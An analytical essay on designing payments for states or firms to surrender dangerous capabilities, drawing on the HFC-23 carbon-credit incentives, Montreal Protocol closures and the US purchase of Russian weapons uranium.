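Firms are in some ways easier to deal with than states. They can usually take a government to court over an unpaid contract, which raises p, and prestige should matter less to them than to a foreign ministry. But Fearon suggests that firms dividing a market under the threat of a price war face the same problem as his two states, if a larger market share helps a firm win the price war. A firm that gives up part of its market is then less able to defend the rest.

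Competition also reduces what the payer gets. If rivals pick up 80 percent of the sales one firm gives up, and their product is just as dangerous, the payer has prevented only a fifth of the harm it paid to prevent. It may need every significant producer to agree, and the last one to sign can then ask for nearly the arrangement's full value.

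## Defining what is given up and setting the baseline

Once a holder and a payer both want a deal, they have to write down what the holder is giving up. They must choose a unit of measurement, decide whether the deal covers the existing stock or the means of producing it, and set a standard for how completely the holder gives up either. They also need a baseline, and a payer that sets it badly can end up funding more of what it wants to eliminate.

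### What to count

The parties can count mass, plants or output, and each choice leaves the holder some way to give up less than the payer expects.

Suppose a payer buys enriched uranium by the kilogram from a holder with 100 kilograms at 60 percent uranium-235 and 1,400 kilograms at 4.4 percent. The holder will sell the reactor-grade pile first and may stop there. Paying by the kilogram of uranium-235 instead would barely help, because each pile contains about 60 kilograms of it. It would work better to set a separate quota for each grade and have the holder give up the most enriched material first.

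Counting plants gives a worn-out plant the same weight as a modern one, much as a simple count of AI chips ignores how powerful each chip is. Counting output is even riskier, because the holder can raise output before the count begins and then be paid for lowering it again.

### How deep the surrender goes

| Depth | What the holder does | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stops production and keeps everything | An order to restart |
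| Disable | Takes out or breaks key parts | New parts, which is quick if the holder kept spares and slow if it has to buy them abroad |
| Dismantle | Takes the plant apart and keeps the pieces | Reassembly and testing |
| Remove | Ships the material or equipment abroad | Making or buying it again |
| Destroy | Burns, melts or crushes it | The same as removal, but the payer can no longer give it back |

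The order in the table is approximate, because a holder with spare parts and experienced staff may rebuild a dismantled capability faster than a holder with fewer resources can restore a disabled one.

The work needed to reverse a surrender is easier to calculate for uranium. Enrichment is measured in separative work units. By the standard formula, producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment, the IAEA's approximate amount for one bomb, takes about 60 units from uranium at 60 percent, 1,300 from uranium at 4.4 percent and 5,400 from natural uranium. The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. The next table shows how long this would take at two hypothetical plants, a large one that can do 5,000 units a year and a small one that can do 500.

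| What the holder does with its 60 percent uranium | Time to one bomb's worth, large plant | Time to one bomb's worth, small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it and stops enriching | 5 days | 45 days |
| Down-blends it to 4.4 percent | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| Ships all enriched uranium abroad | 13 months | 11 years |

These times exclude rearranging the centrifuges and building the weapon, but they still show why a payer should care about both the stock and the plant. If the large plant stays, shipping out all the enriched uranium delays the holder by only about a year. If the holder destroys the large plant but keeps the stock, a small secret plant could finish the enrichment in six weeks. A payer that suspects a hidden plant should therefore prioritize removing the stock, since without it the small plant would need about a decade.

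A deeper surrender also requires the holder to give up more, so the holder will want more in return. It makes sense to offer more for a deeper surrender where the holder could otherwise rebuild the capability quickly, and to accept a shallower one where rebuilding would take years anyway.

### Why the baseline has to come before the offer

To avoid paying for missiles that a holder builds just to scrap, a payer can count only those that existed before anyone expected the offer. Carbon markets are an unusually well-documented example of what happens without this rule, because the factories involved had to publish their production figures.

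The factories made HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for some plastics. Making HCFC-22 always produces some HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas with little use. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell the credits to polluters in rich countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The scheme treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

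Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, reported that burning HFC-23 cost $4 to $6 per kilogram, or about $0.34 to $0.51 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. In their middle case, a credit for one tonne sells for $5 and costs $0.50 to earn. Each kilogram of HFC-23 is equivalent to 11.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning it earns a net $52.65. A plant that makes 4 kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of HCFC-22 therefore gains $2.11 per kilogram of HCFC-22. The refrigerant costs about $1.70 per kilogram to make, so the plant would still profit if it threw the refrigerant away.

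The 4 percent row below comes from their calculation, and the others apply the same arithmetic to lower waste ratios.

| HFC-23 made per unit of HCFC-22 | Net credit income per kg of HCFC-22, credits at $5 | Same, credits at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (ceiling in the first rules) | $2.11 | $4.54 |
| 3% (ceiling in later rules) | $1.58 | $3.40 |
| 1% (ceiling adopted in 2011) | $0.53 | $1.13 |
| 0.2% (campaigners' proposal) | $0.11 | $0.23 |

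Schneider and colleagues warned that if credits sold for more than about $4, building a factory just to burn its waste would be profitable. Credit prices later peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

### What the factories did

The scheme's regulators saw the danger. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes two limits in the rules then in force. A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. The ratio of HFC-23 waste to HCFC-22 output used to calculate credits was also capped, at the plant's lowest annual ratio in that period or 3 percent, whichever was lower. Plants needed at least three years of operation in that period to take part.

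*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) points out that regulators announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003 but set baselines using production through 2004, which gave managers a year or more to raise their own baselines. The paper cites evidence from Michael Wara, an environmental law scholar, that plants did this.

After crediting began, plants seem to have treated their limits as targets. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined each plant's monitoring reports. Before the scheme, waste ratios had ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 percent and often varied from year to year. Under the scheme, the ratio at most plants held steady at or just above the plant's own ceiling. One plant started below its ceiling and then exceeded it in every later report. Another made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it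 reached its yearly limit, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of the next crediting year.

The most telling data come from periods when a plant had reached its yearly limit and couldn't earn more credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in these periods, and that the scheme's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they produced. At Changshu Haike, a Chinese plant, the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 fell to 1.1 percent when credits weren't available, compared with 1.64 percent in its lowest year before the scheme. With credits at $10, running at 1.64 percent instead of 1.1 percent was worth about 61 cents per kilogram of HCFC-22, which sold for $1.50 to $2.

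This comparison rests on two plants and two of about 160 monitoring reports, so something else could explain it. The Methodologies Panel notes that the ratio also depends on the age of the catalyst and on how hard the plant is running. Changshu Haike's output was normal during the five months at 1.1 percent, which rules out at least the second explanation. Chance is also a poor explanation for so many plants settling just above their individual ceilings. The Panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the output limit.

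Evidence closer to an experiment comes from two Russian chemical plants, which earned credits under a sister scheme, Joint Implementation, for burning HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas, SF6. At first, two of the three projects at the plants used the CDM's limits. In June 2011 they dropped the limits and applied the change back to January 2010. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises an analysis by Schneider and Kollmuss, which found that waste of both gases jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011, mostly because the plants made more waste per unit of product. The third project, which never had limits, showed the same pattern when it began earning credits. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of the credits they earned without the limits.

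Waste SF6 at one of the plants rose from 2 percent of useful SF6 to 16.9 percent after the plant could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

According to the Russian projects' original documents, the plants already burned some HFC-23 before the scheme. The documents were revised in 2011 to state that they hadn't, which increased the amount eligible for credits. One auditing firm confirmed the first version and another confirmed the second. The second firm also missed reports that a plant had burned more gas than it had made.

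Even so, the CDM may not have increased total emissions. Munnings and colleagues examined twelve projects in China and Mexico and concluded that cuts that earned no credits nearly balanced the excess credits. Because the baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, plants probably burned a good deal of HFC-23 without earning credits for it. That result depends on projections of how much HFC-23 the plants would have released without the scheme, which nobody can observe. The evidence that factories changed their behaviour to earn credits is strong, but the net effect on the climate could still plausibly be close to zero.

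Cutting HFC-23 emissions through the CDM was expensive in any case. The CDM issued about 540 million credits to 19 HFC-23 projects. At $5 a credit, buyers would have paid $2.7 billion for reductions that cost about $270 million to make.

### How the rules changed

The CDM Executive Board suspended the HFC-23 rules in late 2010 and adopted a revision a year later, according to its *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). The revision lowered the ceiling on the waste ratio to 1 percent. The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had done the same in December 2012.

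The new ceiling reduced the incentive but did not remove it. By the arithmetic above, credit income at 1 percent would still cover the whole cost of making HCFC-22 if credits sold for about $15. CDM Watch (2011) made a similar argument and called for a ceiling of 0.2 percent. The revision also did not apply to crediting periods already running. PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*, a campaign group's press release, objected that the board had just renewed a South Korean project under the old rules, backdated to January 2010, and that the project could receive up to 4.3 million credits as a result.

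Excluding new plants removed the incentive to build a factory for the credits, but it also left anyone who built one for ordinary reasons with no incentive to burn its waste gas. In *CDM Methodologies Panel's Approaches for AM0001*, the regulators considered a compromise in which a plant could use a higher ceiling, such as 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, if it also burned the gas from production lines that couldn't earn credits. The payer in a weapons deal could similarly pay slightly more for eligible material if the holder also hands over the ineligible material.

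### When the payer can't refuse

A better baseline may not be enough. Calel (2011) argues in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that the scheme would have had the same problem even if regulators had known every plant's true baseline.

Suppose a firm can earn 10 from another business or 8 from a refrigerant plant. Burning the plant's waste gas costs 1, and the credits for burning it sell for 5. The plant therefore earns 12 with credits, and is worth building only if the firm expects to get them. The board can announce that it won't give credits to such a plant. But once the plant is running, the firm will release the gas if the board refuses, so the board would rather give the credits. The firm knows this and builds the plant. Repeating the game doesn't help in Calel's model, because the firm does best by building every time.

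Contrary to the earlier suggestion, a baseline in the past may still leave latecomers with something to sell. A payer can declare that it will never buy uranium enriched after a certain date, but if a state enriches some anyway, that uranium is still dangerous and the payer will be tempted to make an exception.

Calel would prefer the board to bind itself to refuse. Failing that, he suggests paying for the cuts directly through a multilateral fund. In the example, a fund that paid only the cost of burning the gas would leave the plant earning 8, so the firm would choose the other business. The board's promise to refuse matters much less when the firm makes little profit from the payment.

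### Paying to close production

Such a fund already existed for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases them out, and its Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for the change. The World Bank carries out projects for the fund. It reports that its partnership with China closed the country's capacity to make CFCs and halons, two especially damaging groups of chemicals, nearly three years ahead of schedule (World Bank, 2013).

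The CDM paid factories for the waste they burned, so a factory had to keep running to keep earning. The Methodologies Panel saw a strong incentive to run old plants past their normal lifetime. By contrast, a payment for closing capacity ends when the factory closes, and the factory can't increase it by producing more beforehand if the contract has already fixed the capacity it covers.

The fund later made an agreement with China over HCFCs, the family of chemicals that includes HCFC-22. According to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), the fund would provide up to $380 million for China to end industrial production of HCFCs by 2030. China also agreed to retire unused capacity. If the fund had paid to close only working plants, the owners could have started the idle ones to make up the lost output.

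The fund pays in instalments, with conditions attached. One of its HCFC agreements, published by UNEP, requires the government to confirm before each instalment that it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas that can keep the country within its treaty limits. So the fund holds the government responsible for the whole industry, including firms that receive no money.

The Montreal Protocol also has baseline problems. When its members agreed in September 2007 to speed up the HCFC phase-out, they set developing countries' limits by average production in 2009 and 2010. Producers could raise their allowances by producing more in those years, and they had about 15 months to prepare. Carbon Market Watch's figures show that production for controlled uses fell between 2007 and 2008, so there was no immediate rush, but they stop before the baseline years. The treaty also exempts HCFC-22 that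 factories use as a raw material. Production for that purpose grew enough in 2008 to offset the fall in production for controlled uses. Much of the growth may have been genuine demand, but a limit that depends on the buyer's intended use is harder to check than a limit on the chemical itself.

### The return of CFC-11

In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported from air measurements that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, had been rising since around 2013. Until then, China's CFC closures had looked like a success, and CFC-11 should have been fading from the atmosphere.

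Measurements from distant stations couldn't show where the gas came from. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their own regions. But at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, concentrations spiked whenever polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers then used computer models and weather data to simulate how pollution travels, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

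In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They traced the increase mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the likely cause was new, unreported production.

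The measurements couldn't show which industry was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that investigations by a campaign group and the *New York Times* had pointed to Chinese foam manufacturers, and that Chinese authorities had already found and closed some illegal plants. The enforcement seems to have worked. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals (2021)* put eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, back to their level before the rise. China has since planned further controls on related chemicals, including compulsory registration for sellers and automatic monitoring of HFC-23, according to Climate Cooperation China.

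The original closures may still have been real. Factories on the agreed list can close for good while someone else who knows the process and has willing customers opens a new one. An inspector who visited only the old sites would have found nothing wrong.

### Drafting rules, and where they stop working

For a designer, the two cases support several rules:

- Set the baseline date before anyone could have expected the offer, and use records made at the time. For HFC-23, ending the baseline period in 2002 would have been much safer than 2004.
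- If the danger comes from a factory, pay for closing capacity, including idle capacity, instead of paying for each tonne of output destroyed.
- Require the holder to surrender everything it has, but calculate the payment from the baseline amount. Extra production then earns nothing, and the payer doesn't have to leave the extra material in the holder's hands.
- Don't let the holder revise the baseline after the deal begins, and don't apply looser rules to past periods. The payer does need scheduled reviews, so that it isn't stuck with a bad formula for years.
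- Make the government answerable for the whole country, and keep measuring beyond the sites on the list.

These rules are much harder to apply to a secret military programme. Refrigerant factories had production records that outsiders could cross-check. A state with a hidden stockpile may be the only party that knows how large it was on the baseline date, and it can forge the records. Choosing an earlier date prevents new production from increasing the compensation, but it makes the stockpile's true size harder to reconstruct.

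Requiring the surrender of everything also has a drawback here. Some HFC-23 plants burned gas above their limits without earning credits for it, but their incinerators were already running and the gas had no other use. Uranium beyond the baseline, by contrast, is valuable to a state that wants a bomb. If handing it over earns nothing and admitting to it is embarrassing, the state has a strong reason to hide it. A payer might do better to cover the cost of handing over material declared late and promise not to punish the delay, even though this slightly rewards having produced more.

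Air monitoring also won't reliably fill the gap. The increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China came to thousands of tonnes a year, yet the paper that traced it appeared about six years after it began. A weapons programme can be significant with only 25 kilograms of uranium-235, most of which never leaves the building.

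## Choosing the benefit and setting its price

A baseline determines how much of a surrender will be rewarded. The two sides must still agree on what the benefit will be and how large.

Four questions help the payer choose a benefit. Can the payer divide the benefit, so that each stage of surrender earns part of it? Can the payer withdraw it if the holder cheats? Could it help the holder build another dangerous capability? Who in the payer's own country has to approve it, and could later block it? The table gives rough answers for a deal in which the United States pays.

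| Benefit | Can the payer divide it? | Can the payer withdraw it? | Can it build dangerous capability? | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes, into any amounts | Only what it hasn't paid yet | Yes, since the holder can spend it on anything | Congress |
| Purchase at market price | Yes, by shipment | It can stop buying | It can keep the industry behind the weapon in business | Trade regulators, and Congress if the purchase needs public money |
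| Technical assistance | Yes, by project | It can stop unfinished work | Sometimes, if the skills or equipment have military uses | Congress |
| Replacement technology, such as a reactor | Poorly | Before delivery; afterwards it can only stop fuel and parts | Often | Export regulators, and Congress if the technology needs public money |
| Sanctions relief | Yes, one sanction at a time | Yes, but the holder keeps what it earned meanwhile | Indirectly, through extra income | The President for some sanctions, Congress for others |
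| Security assurances | Barely | Very easily | Rarely | The President for a political promise, the Senate for a treaty |
| Continuing access to a market or service | Yes, by month or by quantity | Yes, almost at once | Depends on what the access is to | Trade or export regulators |

Being able to withdraw a benefit also has a drawback, because a payer that can withdraw it for good reasons can usually withdraw it for bad ones too. A holder that fears this will ask for a bigger promise. The problem is worst with security assurances, which Ukraine received along with fuel and money.

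Replacement technology does badly on most of the tests. A reactor produces no electricity until it is finished, so the reactors that the United States promised North Korea in the 1990s were hard to match with small steps of disarmament. The technology is also often similar to what the holder is giving up.

The best benefits cost the payer much less than they are worth to the holder. The payer can achieve this by buying something it can use or resell. The American purchase of Russian weapons uranium is the largest example.

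### How the uranium purchase began

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 1991 that the HEU in a nuclear weapon would be worth more than half a million dollars as power-plant fuel. That October he proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy the HEU from Soviet weapons, a few days after he had put the idea to Viktor Mikhailov, the head of the Soviet weapons programme, at a meeting in Washington. In an interview in UxC's *The End of the HEU Deal* (2013), Neff recalled that Mikhailov asked how much he could sell. Neff, who knew something about American production but not about Russian, suggested 500 metric tons, and Mikhailov said he could do that.

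The amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in the deal started as something close to a guess. According to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), an account by a State Department adviser, the Russian government decided in 1992 that 500 tons were surplus to its military needs. The Soviet Union had produced more than 1,000 tons, so the deal covered less than half. Russia and the United States signed the agreement in February 1993. Russia would deliver fuel made from 10 tons of HEU a year for five years and from 30 tons a year for the next fifteen.

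The deal appealed to the United States partly because it might pay for itself. The Energy Department enriched uranium for power companies in old plants that used enormous amounts of electricity. Neff (1993), in *Integrating uranium from weapons into the civil fuel cycle*, pointed out that fuel from Russian weapons could replace some of that enrichment. The department could run its plants less, supply its customers with Russian fuel, and pay Russia out of the savings instead of asking Congress for money.

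Russia had its own reasons to prefer a sale to aid. Unlike Nunn-Lugar aid, a sale brought in dollars that Russia could spend as it chose. Pavlov and Rybachenkov report that some of the money went to reactor safety, the conversion of defence plants and the clean-up of contaminated land. A seller can also set conditions more easily than a recipient of aid can, and Russia refused to let the United States do the blending because the exact isotopic make-up of its weapons uranium was secret.

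### The blending arithmetic

At the full rate, Russia mixed 30 tons of HEU at 90 percent uranium-235 with about 870 tons of uranium at 1.5 percent each year:

(30 × 0.90 + 870 × 0.015) / (30 + 870) = 40.05 / 900 = 4.45 percent

Timbie gives 885 tons of blending material, which makes 915 tons of fuel at 4.40 percent.

About 700 tons of natural uranium would also have diluted the HEU to this level, but the fuel would have contained too much uranium-234 and uranium-236 to meet international specifications. Uranium-234 is highly radioactive, and enrichment concentrates it because it is even lighter than uranium-235. Uranium-236, which absorbs neutrons, was present because some of the Soviet HEU came from used reactor fuel. The solution was to take depleted uranium, the waste left over from decades of enrichment, enrich it to 1.5 percent, and blend in enough of it to dilute both isotopes further.

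Making that blending material took about 4 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. The finished fuel represented about 5.5 million, so Russia had to do nearly three-quarters as much new enrichment as it sold. Timbie calls this an inefficient way to make reactor fuel and says it makes sense only as a way to get rid of weapons material. It also kept Russian enrichment plants busy, which Russia welcomed and the United States could accept because Russia was going to keep nuclear weapons and enrichment plants anyway. The same arrangement would be a poor choice for a holder whose enrichment plants are the main worry.

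### Two prices for one product

A power company normally buys natural uranium from a mining company and pays an enrichment company separately to enrich it. The Russian contract followed this custom and priced the uranium and the enrichment separately. Neff's 1998 article *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, published by the Arms Control Association, gives the original prices. A kilogram of fuel enriched to 4.4 percent takes about 10 kilograms of natural uranium and 6 units of enrichment work, so its price is the sum of what those two amounts cost under the contract.

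| Component | Amount per kg of fuel | Unit price | Value per kg of fuel | Value of all 15,200 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 10 kg | $28.50 | $285 | $4.3 billion |
| Enrichment | 6 units | $82.10 | $493 | $7.5 billion |
| Total | | | $778 | $11.8 billion |

This is the source of the usual $12 billion estimate. That comes to about $600,000 for each of the 20,000 warheads the uranium could have supplied, close to Neff's first calculation.

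The pricing also avoided the problem with the HFC-23 credits, which could make it profitable to produce more of the waste. Making 30 tons of new HEU would have taken Russia about 5.8 million units of enrichment work, and the blending material another 4 million, so it would have used 9.8 million units to sell 5.5 million. Russia would have lost money unless its costs were well below the contract price, and the 500-ton limit meant it couldn't sell any extra. Making ordinary reactor fuel and passing it off as diluted weapons uranium was a more tempting fraud, so American monitors watched the blending.

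### How the deal nearly collapsed

In November 1991, American uranium producers and a union of enrichment workers asked their government to act against cheap Soviet uranium. The Commerce Department responded in June 1992 by requiring a deposit or bond of 116 percent of the value of such imports, which effectively kept them out. The industry grew more nervous at the prospect of uranium from weapons reaching the market. Fletcher Newton, who then worked for a uranium trader, recalls in Columbia University's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026) the fear that government sales of this uranium would sharply lower prices.

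The Suspension Agreement, a settlement reached that October, allowed unlimited imports of the enrichment component of weapons uranium. But it barred new sales of Russian natural uranium whenever the American price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that.

The American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), took over the Energy Department's enrichment business in 1993. Power companies sent USEC natural uranium to enrich, but it gave them Russian fuel instead and left their uranium unused. The contract let USEC put off paying Russia for an equivalent amount until it used or sold the uranium, or until 2013.

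Neff had expected the American plants to use it up through "overfeeding", which means putting more uranium through a plant to save electricity. But USEC bought electricity at below-market rates, so it had little reason to save power. When deliveries began in 1995, Russia was therefore getting prompt payment for only about two-thirds of the value of its fuel.

Congress tried to fix this in April 1996, in the law that prepared USEC for privatisation. The law gave the unused uranium to Russia and let Russia sell a growing share in the United States, from about 4 percent of the market in 1998 to 37 percent from 2009. American power plants used about 17,000 tons a year, so Russia could sell only about 680 tons in 1998, but the fuel due that year would have left it with about 7,300 tons to sell.

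Pavlov and Rybachenkov blame the 1996 law for the crisis and write that before the law, the United States had agreed to pay in full. Timbie and Neff trace the missing payments to the original contract and the trade restrictions. Timbie and Neff's version fits the contract's terms better, but the Russian complaint has some basis, because the law relieved USEC of a debt of about $4 billion and left Russia with the risk that nobody would buy the uranium.

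In June 1998 three Western companies, Cameco, Cogema and Nukem, provisionally agreed to buy most of it. The agreement collapsed within a month. USEC's privatisation had revealed that the Energy Department had given USEC large stocks of uranium, and that USEC planned to sell more than 60 million pounds, well over a year's American consumption, by July 2005. Some uranium price forecasts fell by up to 40 percent, and the three companies no longer wanted to pay the agreed minimum.

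Privatisation also gave USEC a reason to want less Russian fuel. It could produce extra enrichment for less than it paid Russia, and Neff estimated that its profits would roughly triple if the deal ended. Neff, though an advocate for the deal and a harsh critic of USEC, also describes an incident that fits this concern. In 1996, when the government still owned USEC, Russia offered to raise the next year's deliveries from 10 tons of HEU to 18. USEC agreed to 12 and didn't tell American officials about the larger offer.

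USEC asked the government for compensation in 1999 but dropped the request once officials began interviewing possible replacements. It apparently preferred handling Russian fuel to competing with another company that handled it.

Russian law didn't allow the export of state property without a contract for payment, and by the end of 1998 deliveries were 9 tons of HEU behind schedule. In September 1998, President Yeltsin told President Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the deal. Clinton dissuaded him by promising a solution. According to Pavlov and Rybachenkov, deliveries stopped for more than six months and resumed in August 1999.

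The two governments and the companies agreed on a repair in March 1999:

- The United States bought the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries for $325 million. This works out at about $31 a kilogram, when the market price had recently been about $25.
- The Energy Department promised to keep that uranium and some of its own, 22,000 tons in all, off the market for ten years.
- The Western companies received an option to buy most of the later uranium, with no obligation to do so.
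- Russia could take back whatever they didn't buy. This required an exception to the usual American export rules, because the two countries had no nuclear cooperation agreement.

The option was probably the most useful change. Earlier drafts had required the companies to pay for uranium they might not be able to sell for years. Under the new terms they could wait for prices to rise, while Russia still received something of value for every delivery.

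The deal was supposed to pay for itself but ended up needing $325 million from Congress. That was still less than 3 percent of the deal's expected value. A designer could reasonably set aside a similar reserve at the start, so that a dispute over a minor part of the price doesn't stop the surrender.

Payments also needed protection from outside claims. In 2000 a Swiss company called Noga, which claimed that Russia owed it money, sued in the United States to collect. Russia feared it would lose its uranium payments and halted shipments in May. They resumed after the US President issued an order blocking any unlicensed transfer of the assets.

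### The charge of underpricing

In the late 1990s, critics in the Russian media called the deal daylight robbery and said the price should have been about ten times higher. Alexey Mitrofanov, who chaired the geopolitics committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, made the same argument at a 1999 hearing and suggested withdrawing. Rybachenkov, who represented the Foreign Ministry there, replied that the $12 billion reflected world prices when the two sides signed, that the nuclear industry badly needed the money, and that by Western estimates Russia would still have 700 tons of HEU. The Duma rejected withdrawal. Russia couldn't seek a higher bid from a state that wanted a bomb, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help such a state get one.

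The charge is wrong about the price of fuel. Ten times the price would have been about $7,800 a kilogram, and no power company would have paid that when it could get equivalent fuel for $780. The critics would have had a stronger case if they had argued that the United States was also buying security, and that the fuel price included nothing for it. Neff called the deal perhaps the most cost-effective national security initiative in history, which suggests that the United States could have paid much more and still benefited. But a security premium would have needed money from Congress every year, so Russia might have been less likely to receive the larger sum it was promised.

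Russia eventually earned more than the forecast. Tenex, the state company that sold the fuel, preliminarily estimated total revenue at $17 billion, of which $13 billion would go to the federal budget, according to Interfax's *Russia could receive $17 billion from megatons-to-megawatts deal* (2013). Other Russian figures differ. *A Great Uranium Bargain* (2013), from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns Tenex, assigns the whole $17 billion to the budget, while Rosatom's *Short news* reports an Audit Chamber estimate of total revenue at "more than $12 billion". Tenex's estimate is the most detailed, and it takes account of the natural uranium returned to Russia, so some of the $17 billion may not have been cash. Inflation also explains part of the increase, since the forecast used 1993 prices.

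### Why Russia let the deal end

Russia made its last delivery in December 2013 and declined to extend the deal. Rosatom executives said the Russian nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus HEU. Neff added in his interview with UxC that much of it was more contaminated with unwanted isotopes, and that Russia could make fuel for its own reactors without the expensive blending that Western specifications required.

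Better access to the American market probably mattered at least as much. While the deal lasted, Russia could sell very little uranium in the United States unless it came from weapons, and USEC controlled those sales. In February 2008 the two governments agreed that Russia could supply up to 20 percent of American demand from 2014 to 2020, and sell directly to power companies. The first direct contract was worth $1 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia will sell enrichment services directly to U.S. utilities* (2009). By the end of 2013 Rosatom's contracts with American companies came to $11.5 billion, according to TASS's *Rosatom contacts with US energy companies upon completion of HEU-LEU program*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Looks Beyond U.S. to Conquer Uranium Markets* cites analysts who thought direct sales could be more profitable than the old arrangement.

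According to Timbie's 2004 figures, blending 30 tons of HEU brought Russia about $700 million a year, $450 million for enrichment and $250 million for natural uranium. If Russia could instead sell the 4 million units of enrichment work that went into the blending material, it would earn about $330 million and keep the HEU. Giving up the HEU would then earn it only about $370 million a year more, roughly half as much as before.

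So the trade barrier had been part of the inducement. Weapons uranium got continuing access to a market that was otherwise nearly closed, and this advantage shrank when the United States opened the market to other Russian uranium. The United States had good reason to do so, because Russian fuel met almost half of its reactors' needs and USEC had closed one of the country's two enrichment plants in response to the imports. Even in 2023, Russia supplied just over 25 percent of American demand for enriched uranium, according to OSW's *Russia continues to export uranium to United States* (2025). A payer that buys something useful can come to depend on it, which makes its threat to stop buying less believable.

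### Prices that last, and deals without a market price

Using a market price helped officials defend the deal against opponents, but the contract price had to keep up with the market. By 2001, inflation adjustments had raised the contract's enrichment price to about $90 a unit, while market prices had fallen. In 2003, USEC and Tenex switched to a discount from published market prices, averaged over three years. If the market price falls from 100 to 70, the average falls only to 90 in the first year. They also agreed to review the formula if necessary so that Russia would receive at least the original $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013.

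The price also lasted because influential people in Russia depended on the income. Jeffrey Hughes, who worked on the deal at the Energy Department, says in MIT Technology Review's *A Farewell to Arms* that the proceeds "basically were the budget" of Russia's atomic energy ministry at the time. In 1999 the proceeds made up almost 3 percent of federal revenue. When Mitrofanov called for withdrawal, the ministries of defence, foreign affairs and atomic energy all opposed him.

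A market price also helped with Ukraine, which wanted compensation for the uranium in the 1,900 strategic warheads it was sending to Russia. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance with deliveries under the purchase agreement.

Most dangerous things have no market price like this. Nerve agent has no legitimate buyers, and a payer can hardly base its price on a terrorist's offer for a warhead. Payers usually base the price on the holder's costs instead. They cover the destruction, as Nunn-Lugar did, and can add the lawful income that the holder loses. Suppose a plant costs 30 to dismantle and would have earned 50 from lawful products, while closing it is worth 200 to the payer after the cost of monitoring. A price based on cost would be 80, but the holder could ask for 150, and no published figure would show that either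 number was wrong. A later government on either side could then call the price a robbery, and officials defending the deal would have no market figure to cite like the one Rybachenkov used.

The two sides can reduce this problem by agreeing on a valuation formula or an independent valuer before they discuss amounts. They can also pay in something that has a market price, such as fuel. But these measures only help if the holder mainly cares about commercial value. A more accurate valuation of the fuel that Obama offered South Africa wouldn't have helped much, because the South African government cared more about its standing and its right to enrich uranium.

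## One-time offers and time limits

A holder that knows what it is being offered will also want to know how long it has to decide and whether a better offer might follow if it refuses. Time limits range from 60 days in the US-Iran accord of June 2026 to the thirteen years the United States first gave research reactor operators to return their fuel.

A deadline can stop a holder from putting off a decision it would eventually make. It also caps the payer's cost, since the payer knows when it can end the offer and keep the unspent money. Once a fair offer has closed, the payer can also identify holders who probably want to keep the material, because they could have accepted and didn't, and can turn to sanctions or prosecution.

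A one-time offer or time limit works only if the holder believes the payer will stick to it. Like Calel's carbon-market board, the payer has an obvious reason to break its word, because uranium is just as dangerous after the offer closes as before.

### When it pays to wait

A holder should accept now if

B ≥ u + d·r·B'

B is the current offer, and u is the value of keeping the asset while waiting for a possible second offer. B' is the price in that second offer, r is the holder's estimate of the chance that it comes, and d is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received when it comes.

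Suppose B is 100, B' is 120, d is 0.9 and u is 10. Waiting is then worth 10 + 108r, which exceeds 100 only when r is above about 0.83, so the holder would have to be quite sure of a better offer for waiting to make sense.
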